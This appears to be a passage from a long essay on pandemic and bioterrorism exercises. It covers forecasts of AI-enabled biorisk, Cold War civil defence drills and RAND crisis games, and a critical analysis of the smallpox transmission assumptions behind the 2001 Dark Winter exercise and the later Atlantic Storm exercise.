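Exercise designers add details to make a story more convincing to players, but each detail also makes the whole story less likely, because one more thing has to be true. The exercise can still be worth the money, since some of the weaknesses it exposes would matter in any epidemic. But if players are asked afterwards how likely an attack is, the story may have influenced their answer.

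### Asking forecasters for a number

Forecasters can also estimate the odds without first playing through a crisis. The largest such effort on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. LLMs, or large language models, are the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and then again under various assumptions about what AI could do.

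The median expert's first estimate was 0.3 per cent. This rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists at solving problems with laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. The median fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against attempts to get round the safeguards, and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check customers and orders. The superforecasters gave similar answers to the questions about AI abilities.

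These figures fall on both sides of the break-even point. If the epidemic cost $1 trillion, the $1 billion measure would save an average of $300 million a year at 0.3 per cent and $1.5 billion at 1.5 per cent. A minister who trusted the medians would reject it in the first case and fund it in the second. The decision therefore depends on how much weight to give the rise from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

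One difficulty is that the rise is not an estimate of what AI would cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post about the institute's field, explains that people who ask what will happen if a condition is met usually want to know what the condition would cause, and the two can differ. If AI quickly matches virologists, other biological tools may also have become cheaper, and a forecaster would rightly take both into account.

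Later events provided a rough test of the 1.5 per cent figure. Most participants had expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' answers imply that the risk was then about 1.5 per cent. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a later survey of 77 superforecasters and experts in which the median estimate of the risk for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent. This survey used a different panel and a slightly broader definition of the event, which also counted $1 trillion of damage, and some respondents may not have known about the o3 result. Even so, the 1.5 per cent may partly reflect how alarming the condition sounded while it was still hypothetical.

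The later survey also asked respondents to predict the result of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without LLMs. Their median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with LLMs would complete the three main tasks, but 5.2 per cent did. The virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40 per cent, and the superforecasters the most accurate, with 16 per cent, although the groups were too small for firm comparisons. When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

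That is a small change after such a large surprise, but it may be reasonable. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that access to biological knowledge is only one part of the chain that leads to harm. The question also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with what novices can learn from a chatbot. The spread of opinion is more worrying. In the first round, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005 per cent or lower, and a quarter put it at 1 per cent or higher, at least 200 times as high. The higher group would have bought the $1 billion measure. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some of the agreement may be imitation.

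A model with explicit steps makes such disagreements easier to trace. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk from individuals and very small groups by multiplying quantities such as the number of people with the necessary skills, the share who would try and the chance that an attack would become an epidemic. He puts the yearly probability at 0.15 per cent, rising to 1 per cent if AI gave substantial help with both laboratory work and planning. The 90 per cent range for the higher figure is 0.15 to 13 per cent, which includes his starting estimate. With that help, the number of capable people rises about elevenfold but the risk only about sevenfold, partly because he assumes that the newly capable are less inclined to attack than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology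 Skills*, by contrast, predicts a rise of "orders of magnitude" once hundreds of millions of people have the skills.

Uncertain estimates can gain authority as other people use them. The economic study *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) used forecasts from an earlier tournament as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe, on the ground that they were probably the best in existence. They may well have been, but Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in that tournament generally gave lower risks than the biological experts did. The result of a cost-benefit analysis could therefore depend on which group the economist chose.

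In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a dashboard of AI models' forecasts of dangers including human-caused epidemics. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) notes that a model had matched superforecasters on its benchmark that July. The dashboard's four models gave a 6 per cent chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, while the institute's human experts had given 2 per cent on a similar question. Nobody can yet say which estimate is closer, because accuracy on questions that are soon resolved may not carry over to events that have never happened.

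After a worker at a Siberian laboratory reportedly died of plague in October 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Top Forecasters On The Plague* published an estimate by a team called Sentinel that there was a 0.7 per cent chance of more than 1,000 plague deaths worldwide in the next 12 months. An AI forecaster gave 1 per cent and noted that the worst recent year had seen 79 deaths. Both could start from past death counts and adjust for the new case. The 0.3 per cent estimate for a human-caused epidemic, which implies one event in about 330 years, has no such count behind it. A 2028 without an epidemic would be almost as likely if the true risk were 3 per cent as if it were 0.03 per cent.

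## Civil defence drills and Cold War crisis games

In the 1950s, long before bioterrorism became a concern, American officials held drills simulating Soviet nuclear strikes on their own cities, while strategists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the US Air Force, acted out international crises. Pandemic exercises descend from both practices and from the less visible work of planners who mapped what a bomb would destroy. Critics sometimes hold this history against pandemic exercises because many of the nuclear drills now look absurd.

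### Operation Alert

In 1954 the Federal Civil Defense Administration (FCDA) began holding Operation Alert, an annual rehearsal of nuclear war in dozens of cities. According to PBS's *Operation Alert*, people in the target areas had to take cover for fifteen minutes while officials tested their communications and practised leaving Washington. The next day's newspapers reported how many bombs had fallen and how many people had died in the simulated attack. President Dwight Eisenhower argued in his *Memorandum to Federal Agencies Directing Participation in a National Civil Defense Exercise* that preparedness would limit the damage of any disaster and could "powerfully deter aggression itself".

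The best-documented exercise took place in June 1955. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Civil Defense, 1955* describes a simulated attack on 61 cities, 13 of which had no advance notice. About 15,000 government workers left Washington, and Eisenhower signed a proclamation of emergency in his car on the way to a hidden site in Virginia. The organisers wanted to know whether officials could run the government from such sites, according to the CIA's *IAC Plan for Operation Alert 1955* (1955).

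Responses to the exercise were mixed. Houston evacuated 275 downtown blocks, but most drivers and pedestrians in Philadelphia carried on as usual. In New York, the all-clear sounded four minutes early. The civil defence director of Peoria, Illinois, refused to make his volunteers take a day off work to "run around with arm bands on". A deputy director in Washington lost his job after calling the exercise a show.

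That evening the FCDA put the imaginary dead at five million. Guy Oakes's *The Cold War Conception of Nuclear Reality* (1993) gives an estimate of 8.2 million. New York's share was 2,991,280, according to *What Happened on June 15?*, a pamphlet in defence of pacifists who had refused to take part. That precise figure depended entirely on what the planners assumed about the bomb. Such figures could still influence decisions. The City of Portland's *Report on Operation Green Light* (1955) describes a real evacuation test that the Oregon city held that September. Its account of the decision to hold the test begins with the mayor hearing that Operation Alert had hypothetically saved more than 70,000 of his citizens.

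Oakes argues that the drills had a purpose officials did not advertise, which was to persuade citizens that they could survive a nuclear war, because the policy of deterrence needed them to accept the risk of one. Planners did this by dividing the catastrophe into manageable jobs. In 1956, for instance, a hospital in Canton, Ohio, moved out 270 "patients", played by Scouts and other volunteers, in 45 minutes. The White House also ran the official press centre and kept reporters away from the relocation sites, so that their stories would match its own. In 1955, however, reporters read about the simulated attacks on the wire services hours before the official announcements.

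The drills and reassuring publicity continued even though Eisenhower had privately lost confidence in their message. On the last day of the 1955 exercise he told his cabinet that "all the ordinary processes by which we run this country will simply not work". The following January he wrote in his diary about a study in which a surprise attack left 65 per cent of the population needing medical care. He noted that the damage depended less on American defences than on how many bombs the Soviet Union had.

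Operation Alert misled the public, but the president learned something from it. Oakes thinks the 1955 exercise probably changed the cabinet's mind. Officials might have reached the same conclusion without it, though, because an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had spread fallout over 7,000 square miles in March 1954.

Oakes also argues that civil defence is paradoxical because it depends on working roads, power stations and volunteers, so a country that can carry it out has already survived and does not need it. But an attack need not damage every place equally. In 1956 the people of Wright City, Missouri, practised feeding and treating evacuees from St Louis, 44 miles away, and such help could have saved lives if St Louis alone had been hit. The paradox is more convincing for an attack that wrecks the whole country, which Eisenhower had come to expect.

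In *The Imaginary War*, Oakes treats civil defence as a way of managing public fear. In *Stages of Emergency*, the performance historian Tracy Davis (2007) studies the drills as theatre and compares them in the United States, Canada and Britain. In some tests people lived shut in shelters for up to two weeks. In British first-aid training, participants acted out wounds and mental trauma, and some were convincing enough to cast doubt on the planners' assumptions, so organisers could learn something even from a theatrical drill.

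Davis also found that the exercises governments held after 2001 produced recommendations very similar to those from Cold War exercises. Governments may have failed to fix the problems, or such exercises may produce much the same recommendations whatever the threat.

On 15 June 1955, 28 pacifists sat in New York's City Hall Park and refused to take cover when the sirens sounded for a civil defence drill. Their letter to the acting mayor said that the drills "help to create the illusion" that a nation can shield its people from war, and their pamphlet added that the drills conditioned the public to expect war instead of working for peace. Critics of preparedness still use this argument. Police arrested all 28, along with a shoeshine man who had been getting a drink of water. A magistrate called the defendants "murderers" who had contributed to the deaths of the three million people "theoretically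 killed" in the drill.

The protests grew. Pace University's *Anti Civil Defense Drill Protests* puts the crowd in City Hall Park at 1,000 in 1960, and Marquette University's *Civil Defense Drill Protests* puts it at almost 2,000 in 1961. The Satyagraha Foundation's *How We Defeated Compulsory Air Raid Drills in New York City*, a protester's memoir, gives much of the credit to Janice Smith, a young woman who brought scores of mothers with baby carriages. The 1961 drill was the last, though the protesters may not deserve all the credit for that, because President John F. Kennedy was by then promoting fallout shelters.

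### Crisis games at RAND

In Operation Alert, the bombs fell at scripted times whatever officials did, and nobody played the Soviet Union. In RAND's political games, which began in the mid-1950s, teams of specialists played governments, including those on the opposing side. They wrote down their moves, and referees ruled on whether each move was feasible. The referees also played "Nature", introducing events outside any government's control, such as a famine or the death of a leader.

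Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, valued the games for teaching, for testing a strategy before it was used in real events, and for suggesting research questions. They did not list prediction among the uses. The method was still new enough to seem odd, and Bloomfield (1959), in *Political Gaming*, told the US Army War College that people still raised their eyebrows at grown men playing such games.

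Live opponents are useful in a game because they can do things the planners have not thought of. In 1964 the American military ran games called Sigma about the war in Vietnam. The players acting for North Vietnam endured the bombing and kept sending men south, much as the real government later did. President Lyndon Johnson nevertheless began sustained bombing the following year.

Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, relied more on written scenarios. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) he described how a nuclear war might begin and what the country would be like afterwards. One table paired 2 million deaths with one year of economic recovery, and 160 million deaths with 100 years. In *Thinking About the Unthinkable* (1962) he defended scenarios as artificial case histories that partly make up for the shortage of real ones. This is close to what Collier calls enactment.

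Kahn's scenarios included an enemy who reacted, but Kahn chose the reactions. Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped run crisis games, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. A scenario written by one person is therefore limited to what its author can imagine, even if the author is brilliant. An exercise with a fixed script has a similar limit, because the players can surprise one another but the attacker does only what is in the script.

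### Mapping what would break

Collier and Lakoff describe a third source of today's exercises in their essay *Distributed Preparedness* (2008) and book *The Government of Emergency* (2021). Before the Second World War, American air force planners had worked out which power stations, railways and factories an enemy depended on most. After the war, civil defence planners asked the same question about American cities.

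Civil defence planners marked an assumed point of explosion on a map, drew rings around it, and counted the people, hospitals and water mains in each ring. If 200,000 people lived in the inner ring, where planners expected nine in ten to die, and 500,000 in the next, where they expected four in ten to die, they would predict 380,000 deaths. They could then compare the number of injured with the hospital beds left standing and arrange for towns outside the rings to make up the shortage.

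This method, vulnerability mapping, produces a list of what would run out, as a pandemic exercise does. It represents the attacker only by the size and position of a bomb, because planners can count the surviving beds without knowing why someone attacked. According to Collier and Lakoff, officials later applied this way of thinking to natural disasters, energy shortages and failures of other systems that daily life depends on.

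Robert Kupperman, a mathematician, helped bring it into planning for terrorism. He worked at the White House's Office of Emergency Preparedness, led a government study of terrorism in the 1970s, and then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. In 1984 he and James Woolsey, a future director of the CIA, produced a CSIS report, *America's Hidden Vulnerabilities*, on the dangers to a society that depends on networks. By the early 1990s Kupperman was writing about biological terrorism. CSIS also ran crisis simulations in the 1980s, but these still included an enemy with plans of its own.

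### From nuclear war to disease

Public health officials had begun preparing for germ warfare much earlier. Alexander Langmuir was chief epidemiologist at the Communicable Disease Center, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 1951, during the Korean War, he used fear of a biological attack to win support for the Epidemic Intelligence Service, which trained doctors to investigate outbreaks. He reasoned that health departments could recognise a deliberate epidemic only if they were good at recognising natural ones.

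The service helped to trace cases of polio to faulty batches of vaccine in 1955 and tracked an influenza pandemic in 1957. Langmuir had obtained the service by warning of an attack that never came, but its officers were useful anyway, and each outbreak showed how well they had been trained. Lakoff quotes Woolsey as saying that disease used as a weapon put officials in a world they had never been in before. That may have been true of defence strategists, but Langmuir had worked on the problem for decades.

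Senior officials began taking part in rehearsals of biological attacks in the late 1990s. In March 1998 about forty officials from more than a dozen federal agencies worked through a scenario in which terrorists spread a genetically engineered virus along the Mexican border. Judith Miller and William Broad reported in the *New York Times* that April that the fictional outbreak soon overwhelmed state and local services and exposed gaps in medical care and legal authority.

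Two years later, in May 2000, officials held the first TOPOFF (short for "top officials"), one of a series of large exercises that Congress had ordered. They responded to a simulated plague outbreak in Denver and a simulated chemical attack in Portsmouth, New Hampshire, while a related exercise near Washington dealt with radioactive material. Unlike players in a tabletop exercise, many participants worked from their normal offices and hospitals and had little advance notice.

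Thomas Inglesby, Rita Grossman and Tara O'Toole studied the Denver exercise in *A Plague on Your City* (2001). They described how conference calls with 50 to 100 people slowed decisions. Reported deaths ranged from 950 to more than 2,000, even though the outbreak was fictional and the exercise's organisers could have supplied the number.

TOPOFF resembles Operation Alert more than a RAND game because it used volunteers and real workplaces in several cities at once. The second exercise, held in Seattle and Chicago in 2003, gave participants much more advance information than the first. This let more agencies prepare and learn together, but made the exercise a poorer test of how they would cope with a surprise.

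### What Dark Winter inherited

Lakoff argues that Dark Winter differed from the Cold War games mainly in having no enemy team, or red team, which left the disease as the only opponent. Players in the older games tried to understand what an enemy wanted, while Dark Winter's players studied their own country's weaknesses.

The exercise was otherwise closely connected to the older games. According to the Center for Health Security, John Hamre of CSIS conceived it, and Woolsey played the director of the CIA. As in the RAND games, the organisers acted as aides who briefed the players.

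Lakoff's contrast is slightly too sharp, because Cold War games had also exposed weaknesses at home. In *Dilemmas in the Politico-Military Conduct of Escalating Crises*, Averch and Lavin (1965) played out hypothetical crises and found that political leaders often failed to adapt their policies to the limits of military command. Leaving out the opponent was not new either, since Operation Alert had done so from the start. Dark Winter used a scripted attack, as civil defence drills had, but staged it in a room like those RAND had used for its games.

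Specialists in public health and biodefence now helped to write the scenario, and the ending was also different. Operation Alert was meant to show that the country would pull through, while Dark Winter's designers made assumptions that ruled out success. The designers of both exercises settled the outcome in advance, so neither outcome is evidence of how a real attack would end.

Leaving out the attackers made sense, because terrorists can't steer an epidemic once it has begun. But without attackers in the game, nobody had the job of asking whether a group could make the weapon, why it would choose that one, or how the police might stop it. Players who started with an outbreak were bound to conclude that the country needed more vaccine and better plans. They had no chance to find out whether spending the same money on catching terrorists would do more good.

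The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Planning for Pandemics* mentions "duck and cover", the drill in which American schoolchildren hid under their desks, as an early example of the preparedness exercise. That drill was foolish, but this history does not show that pandemic exercises are unsound. Eisenhower learned from another exercise, Operation Alert, that his government's public assurances were wrong.

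## Dark Winter and its smallpox transmission rate

Dark Winter's designers took their rate of ten infections per patient from smallpox outbreaks in Europe, but most researchers who have studied the historical record put the usual figure between two and six. The choice of ten is central to Leitenberg's charge of exaggeration.

The exercise took place on 22 and 23 June 2001 at Andrews Air Force Base, outside Washington. Tara O'Toole and Thomas Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre wrote the scenario with Randy Larsen and Mark DeMier of ANSER, a non-profit research institute. CSIS administered the exercise, and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City paid for it. Nunn played the president, and David Gergen, a veteran White House adviser, played his national security adviser. William Sessions, a former director of the FBI, played the FBI director, and Frank Keating,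 the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. Five journalists questioned the president at a mock press conference.

### Three meetings in a fictional December

The players met three times as the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy. The meetings fall on 9, 15 and 22 December 2002 in the Center for Health Security's final script. The council had planned to discuss sending troops to the Persian Gulf, where Iraqi forces were threatening Kuwait. Instead, Nunn opened the first meeting by announcing that doctors had confirmed smallpox in Oklahoma City. The disease no longer existed in nature, so someone had presumably released it on purpose.

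Unknown to the players, the designers had assumed that terrorists infected 3,000 people in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Atlanta and Philadelphia around 1 December. The players knew that there were 20 confirmed and 30 suspected cases, and that the country had 12 million doses of vaccine, enough for about one American in 24.

The players' aides offered three policies, each of which reserved 2.5 million doses for the armed forces. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and essential workers would leave 8.9 million doses, vaccinating everyone in the three cities would leave 6.1 million, and doing that while also sending doses to every state would leave 1.4 million. The players chose to concentrate on contacts and on health and safety workers in the affected states. This approach, called ring vaccination, surrounds each patient with immune people.

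By the second meeting there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and 300 people had died. A riot at a vaccination site in Philadelphia had killed two people, and only 1.25 million doses remained. During the meeting, the players learned that the governor of Texas had closed the border with Oklahoma. By the third meeting there were 16,000 cases in 25 states and 1,000 deaths, including 200 from the vaccine itself. The vaccine had run out, and new doses were at least four weeks away. O'Toole, playing the deputy health secretary, showed a chart projecting 30,000 cases by 3 January, 300,000 by 20 January, and 3 million cases and a million deaths by 6 February. Near the end of the meeting, anonymous letters threatened new attacks unless American forces left Saudi Arabia and the Gulf.

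Accounts differ on how far the epidemic spread abroad. O'Toole's slide gave ten countries, while the Center for Health Security's web page and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002) both give 15. Accounts of the projected deaths also differ, which matters more because it affects the charge of exaggeration. The briefing notes described the figures on the chart as "highly speculative". According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), a summary of the designers' article, health experts told the players that they expected to contain the epidemic. Three million was the worst case, in which no more vaccine arrived and broad containment measures proved impossible. Dave Duffy, retelling the exercise in the magazine *Backwoods Home*, dropped these conditions and wrote that within seven weeks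 "one million Americans were dead", although the fictional death toll when play stopped was 1,000.

### Why the designers chose ten

Between 1958 and 1973, travellers repeatedly brought smallpox into European countries that had eliminated it. Dark Winter's designers based their transmission rate on 34 of these outbreaks. *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, by the anthropologist Ronald Barrett (2006), traces their main assumptions to the 1972 outbreak in Yugoslavia, the worst imported outbreak in Europe after the Second World War. That February, a man returned to Kosovo from a pilgrimage to Mecca and apparently infected 11 people without falling ill himself. The next generation had 142 patients, about 13 for each of the 11.

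Dark Winter's rate of ten is therefore lower than the rate in the outbreak the designers mainly relied on. They also had reason to think Americans were more vulnerable than Yugoslavs. Yugoslavia was relatively well vaccinated, while the United States had stopped routine vaccination in 1972, and the designers assumed that only a fifth of Americans still had some immunity. According to Duffy, they considered ten a conservative figure for such a susceptible and mobile population.

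But the Yugoslav outbreak soon stopped growing. It ended with 174 cases, so the 142 patients infected only about 20 more people, or one for every seven patients. By then the government had isolated patients and their contacts and, with foreign help, was vaccinating the whole country. On O'Toole's chart, each generation of patients was ten times as large as the one before, up to February. The designers had taken a rate from the weeks before anyone knew smallpox was back and applied it to the two months after officials found it.

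In Yugoslavia, doctors confirmed smallpox on 14 March, several weeks after the pilgrim's return. In Dark Winter, officials confirmed it on 9 December, when the first patients had only just fallen ill and vaccine could still protect many of their contacts. Barrett still thinks that without foreign help Yugoslavia would probably have followed the path on the Dark Winter chart, and the players had run out of vaccine too. The chart was a fair picture of an epidemic that nobody could control, so whether it suited the exercise depends on whether the players ever had a chance to control theirs.

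### The same outbreak at different rates

The chart's figures come from simple multiplication. The table below starts with the 3,000 people the terrorists infected and shows the new cases in each of the next three generations.

| People infected by each patient | Next generation | Second | Third | Total, with the first 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,333,000 |
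| 6 | 18,000 | 108,000 | 648,000 | 777,000 |
| 3 | 9,000 | 27,000 | 81,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 12,000 | 24,000 | 45,000 |

The table leaves out control measures such as isolation and vaccination. It also leaves out immunity from old vaccinations and from surviving the disease, except to the extent that the chosen rate already allows for it. At every rate, a real epidemic would probably be smaller than the table shows. The rows are still worth comparing, because the third generation is 37 times as large at a rate of ten as at a rate of three. Even a rate of three produces 120,000 cases and, with the 30 per cent death rate that the designers assumed, 36,000 deaths, so the scenario could have been frightening without a rate of ten.

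### What the historical record supports

Two groups of researchers published estimates within months of the exercise. Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), most of whom worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, assumed in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* that each patient infected three others. They calculated that quarantine alone would stop an outbreak that began with 100 infected people if officials isolated at least half of the people with visible symptoms every day. If officials isolated only a quarter each day, they would also need enough vaccination to cut transmission by a third. Even with both measures and a transmission rate of three, the outbreak would last a year and cause about 4,200 cases.

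The British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach complained in *Nature* that December that published estimates ran from 1.5 to more than 20, a range too wide to be of practical use. They estimated 4 to 6 for a modern society, but thought that each patient might infect 10 to 12 people early on, before doctors recognised the disease. HealthDay's *Predicting a Potential Terrorist Threat*, which quotes Leach, reports that the number would fall to six as the authorities took action. Gani and Leach's work is the best independent support for the designers' figure, but it also undermines the chart, because they expected a rate of ten only at the start of an outbreak.

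The broadest review, *Transmission patterns of smallpox* (Bhatnagar, Stoto and colleagues, 2006), found 51 outbreaks in Europe and North America since the Second World War and calculated how many people the first patients had infected. The median was 2, and the range was 0 to 38. The review also found that most outbreaks had fewer than five cases and ended within one generation of transmission.

That median describes a typical outbreak, which may differ from the average across all patients, so it doesn't by itself show that the designers' rate was too high. Suppose ten travellers bring smallpox home. Eight of them infect one person each, one infects two people and one infects 30. The median is 1, but the mean is 4. A country with a single imported case will probably have a small outbreak. A country with 3,000 cases at once will almost certainly have many patients like the traveller who infected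 30, so the mean is a better guide to the total. The designers were therefore justified in choosing a rate above the median, but theirs was far above Leitenberg's historical average of three. *Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination*, a 2004 modelling study, treated rates of two to five as plausible for historical smallpox.

*Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* (2014) reanalysed European outbreaks from 1958 to 1973, the period that the designers had used, and found that some patients infected far more people than others did. It estimated that patients who caught smallpox locally passed it on 75 per cent less than the travellers who had imported it, and attributed the drop to control measures. If the designers had started at ten infections per patient and then applied the same reduction, each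 later generation would have been 2.5 times as large as the one before. The epidemic would still have grown, but the third generation would have numbered about 190,000 instead of 3 million.

Transmission also depends on where patients are. Most infections in the post-war outbreaks occurred in places where patients were receiving care, according to Barrett. Smallpox usually spread through close contact, and an appendix to *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon* reports that attack rates were about 87 per cent lower among unvaccinated people outside a patient's household. A hospital could therefore see much less transmission than the historical average if it isolated patients quickly, or much more if it mistook smallpox for chickenpox. Dark Winter's briefers told the players about a German hospital where, by their account, one patient who never left his room infected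 30 people.

All these estimates come from a time when doctors had seen smallpox and many people had been vaccinated. In a 2003 review of smallpox models, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and colleagues pointed out that modellers have to rely on historical studies done before the disease was eradicated, and urged them to make the uncertainties clear to policymakers. Dark Winter's briefers told the players that "historically" a single case had infected 13 to 20 others, which is true of only the worst outbreaks. They could have given the full range, from no further cases to dozens. In the third meeting, they used the arrival of smallpox among the Aztecs as a historical precedent, with a slide saying that half the Aztecs had died of it. The organisers can defend a rate of ten as a fictional input, but that does not justify a misleading statement about real history.

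### What the players could change

Leitenberg also complained that high transmission rates left players almost powerless in exercises simulating pneumonic plague. Historically, each case of the disease has infected about one other person, but he found indications that the designers of two later TOPOFF exercises had used a rate of five, and that those of an exercise in July 2000 had used ten.

Dark Winter's numbers partly support him. The chart projected 30,000 cases in the generation after the attack, exactly ten for each of the original 3,000. Yet the government had begun vaccinating contacts on the day of the first meeting and had distributed all its vaccine by then. As far as the figures show, these efforts prevented no cases. The briefers suggested that officials had missed some contacts or reached them too late, or that the vaccine had not worked. Any of these might happen in a real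 outbreak, but it seems unlikely that the vaccine would have made no difference. CIDRAP News reports that the controllers worked the players' decisions into the scenario, but those decisions do not seem to have changed the number of infections.

The charge is weaker for the first two meetings. Smallpox takes 9 to 17 days to cause symptoms, so the patients the players knew about on 15 December had caught it directly from the attack, and the transmission rate had not yet added to their number. By then hospitals were short of staff and isolation rooms, states were defying Washington, and nine tenths of the vaccine was gone. The 2,000 cases and the public's fear of more had caused those problems.

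The vaccine shortage did not depend on the rate of ten either. The script allows a reader to account for the missing doses:

- 1.75 million for the armed forces and the National Guard
- 3 million for Oklahoma, Georgia and Pennsylvania
- 6 million for twelve other states

That leaves 1.25 million of the original 12 million doses. The players had decided to vaccinate mainly contacts, but on 11 December, between the first and second meetings, political pressure in the scenario led the government to vaccinate more widely. The players heard about it four days later, after the doses were gone. The briefers assumed 100 contacts per patient, so even 16,000 patients would have had only 1.6 million contacts. On those figures, the government would have had plenty of vaccine if it had followed the players' policy and been able to find the contacts.

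The vaccine shortage is still plausible. New York vaccinated more than six million people after health officials found smallpox there in 1947. Meltzer and colleagues calculated that past campaigns had used a median of 2,155 doses for each case. At that rate, 12 million doses would cover fewer than 6,000 cases, while a transmission rate of three would produce 12,000 cases by the second generation. Governments might use far fewer doses per case in a large epidemic, but the finding that the country had too little vaccine holds across a wide range of transmission rates. The hopelessness of the last meeting depends more on the rate chosen.

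### What the designers left out of the Yugoslav outbreak

Barrett accepts that the designers had reasons for planning around a bad case, but objects that they took the numbers from the Yugoslav outbreak and ignored the conditions that had produced them. Kosovo had 5 per cent of the country's people and 71 per cent of its smallpox cases. Most people there were Albanian, and the Serbian majority had long discriminated against them. The province had fewer and worse clinics than the rest of the country, and no major medical laboratory. Village surveys suggested that up to 30 per cent of its people were unvaccinated.

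The day after doctors confirmed smallpox, the government mobilised 65 surveillance and vaccination teams. Forty of the teams were made up of regular soldiers, few of whom spoke Albanian or knew how to vaccinate properly. The teams tried ring vaccination, but few Albanians trusted the government enough to name the people they had met. Many believed that the vaccine caused abortions, and when soldiers vaccinated pregnant women, some suspected a plot to exterminate Albanians. The army then surrounded whole villages and vaccinated everyone in them. When 29 second-generation patients turned up in Belgrade, the capital, the government diverted vaccine there.

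On this evidence, the rate of 13 partly reflected distrust and poor health care. Transmission also varied within Kosovo. The pilgrim infected none of the 37 people on the bus with him and none of the 21 members of his household, some of whom were unvaccinated children. According to Barrett, the designers assumed that a patient was equally likely to infect anyone. If they had modelled poor and well-served communities separately, the players might have learned that building clinics and trust before an epidemic would slow it down. Instead, the main obstacles the players saw were low immunity and a lack of vaccine.

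Barrett blames the label "bioterrorism", which he thinks draws attention to the attackers and away from the conditions in which a disease spreads. His point about the model is convincing, but he overstates how little the players heard about society. The scenario included contacts who ignored requests to stay at home, rumours that the government was denying vaccine to poor neighbourhoods, and reports that officials were more likely to isolate poor people and people of colour. He acknowledges that participants later told Congress that public trust and local health services needed attention. But distrust in the scenario was a result of the epidemic, while in Kosovo it existed long before the epidemic and helped the disease to spread.

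### The designers' defence

O'Toole, Mair and Inglesby (2002) wrote in *Shining Light on "Dark Winter"* that the exercise was meant to examine the challenges senior policymakers would face after a biological attack. As CIDRAP News reports, they wrote that the assumptions about initial infections and transmission "were not intended to be definitive mathematical predictors or models". They drew their seven lessons from what the players did and said, and most of these lessons do not depend on a transmission rate of ten. The players knew little about bioterrorism, wanted information that nobody could give them, and argued over whether the states or Washington should decide. Keating, who said that he and his fellow governors would not let the federal government turn their states into "leper colonies", would probably have objected just as strongly with a tenth as many cases.

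Their defence is less convincing on the size of the epidemic. Lakoff quotes the designers as wanting to make senior national security experts more aware of the "scope and character" of the threat, and to prompt action. An audience can learn about the character of an attack from a fictional epidemic of any size, but its scope depends on the transmission rate. To give officials a better idea of how big the danger was, the designers needed a rate they could defend as likely, or several rates to choose from.

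Dark Winter's audience learned that the country failed at a transmission rate of ten, but not whether it would have coped at three or five. Defenders can also call the exercise a stress test, but a stress test should find the point of failure, as an engineer does by recording the load at which a bridge fails. With little extra work, the controllers could have run the players' decisions through the arithmetic at several rates and told Congress which failures occurred at every rate and which only at the highest.

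### The lower rate in Atlantic Storm

On 14 January 2005 O'Toole, Inglesby and Larsen helped to lead Atlantic Storm, an exercise in which terrorists release smallpox in several countries at about the same time. According to the Center for Health Security's *Scenario Planning Assumptions* (2005), the organisers assumed that each patient in the first generation infected three others and each patient in the second only 0.25, or one new case for every four patients. They chose the lower figure to allow for vaccination and other control measures. They also lowered the death rate from 30 to 25 per cent because some victims would have modern health care and some adults would still have a little immunity.

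These rates would have produced a very different Dark Winter. The 3,000 original cases would have led to 9,000 more, then 2,250, then about 560, and fewer after that. The total after three generations would have been about 14,800. The 2001 exercise had already reached 16,000 cases by its third meeting, when the epidemic was still growing. The new pattern also looks more like the Yugoslav outbreak, which spread rapidly and then declined quickly once the authorities responded.

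Leitenberg called the change a major correction and noted that a member of the group had still been defending the rate of ten in the spring of 2004. The organisers may have had reasons besides the criticism. By 2005 the United States had bought far more smallpox vaccine, which made effective control easier to assume. That helps to explain the 0.25, but not the drop from ten to three, because the organisers used three for every country in the exercise, however much vaccine it had. New research is a more likely explanation for that drop, since most estimates published after Dark Winter had been well below ten.

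Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack* describes Atlantic Storm's simultaneous attacks as a worst case, although the exercise's project director said that the organisers had tried hard to be conservative. Leitenberg thought the exercise's attackers far less plausible than its transmission rate. Even with the lower transmission rate, countries that had vaccine were reluctant to share it with those that did not.

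## How exercises write their attackers, from Atlantic Storm to AI-designed viruses

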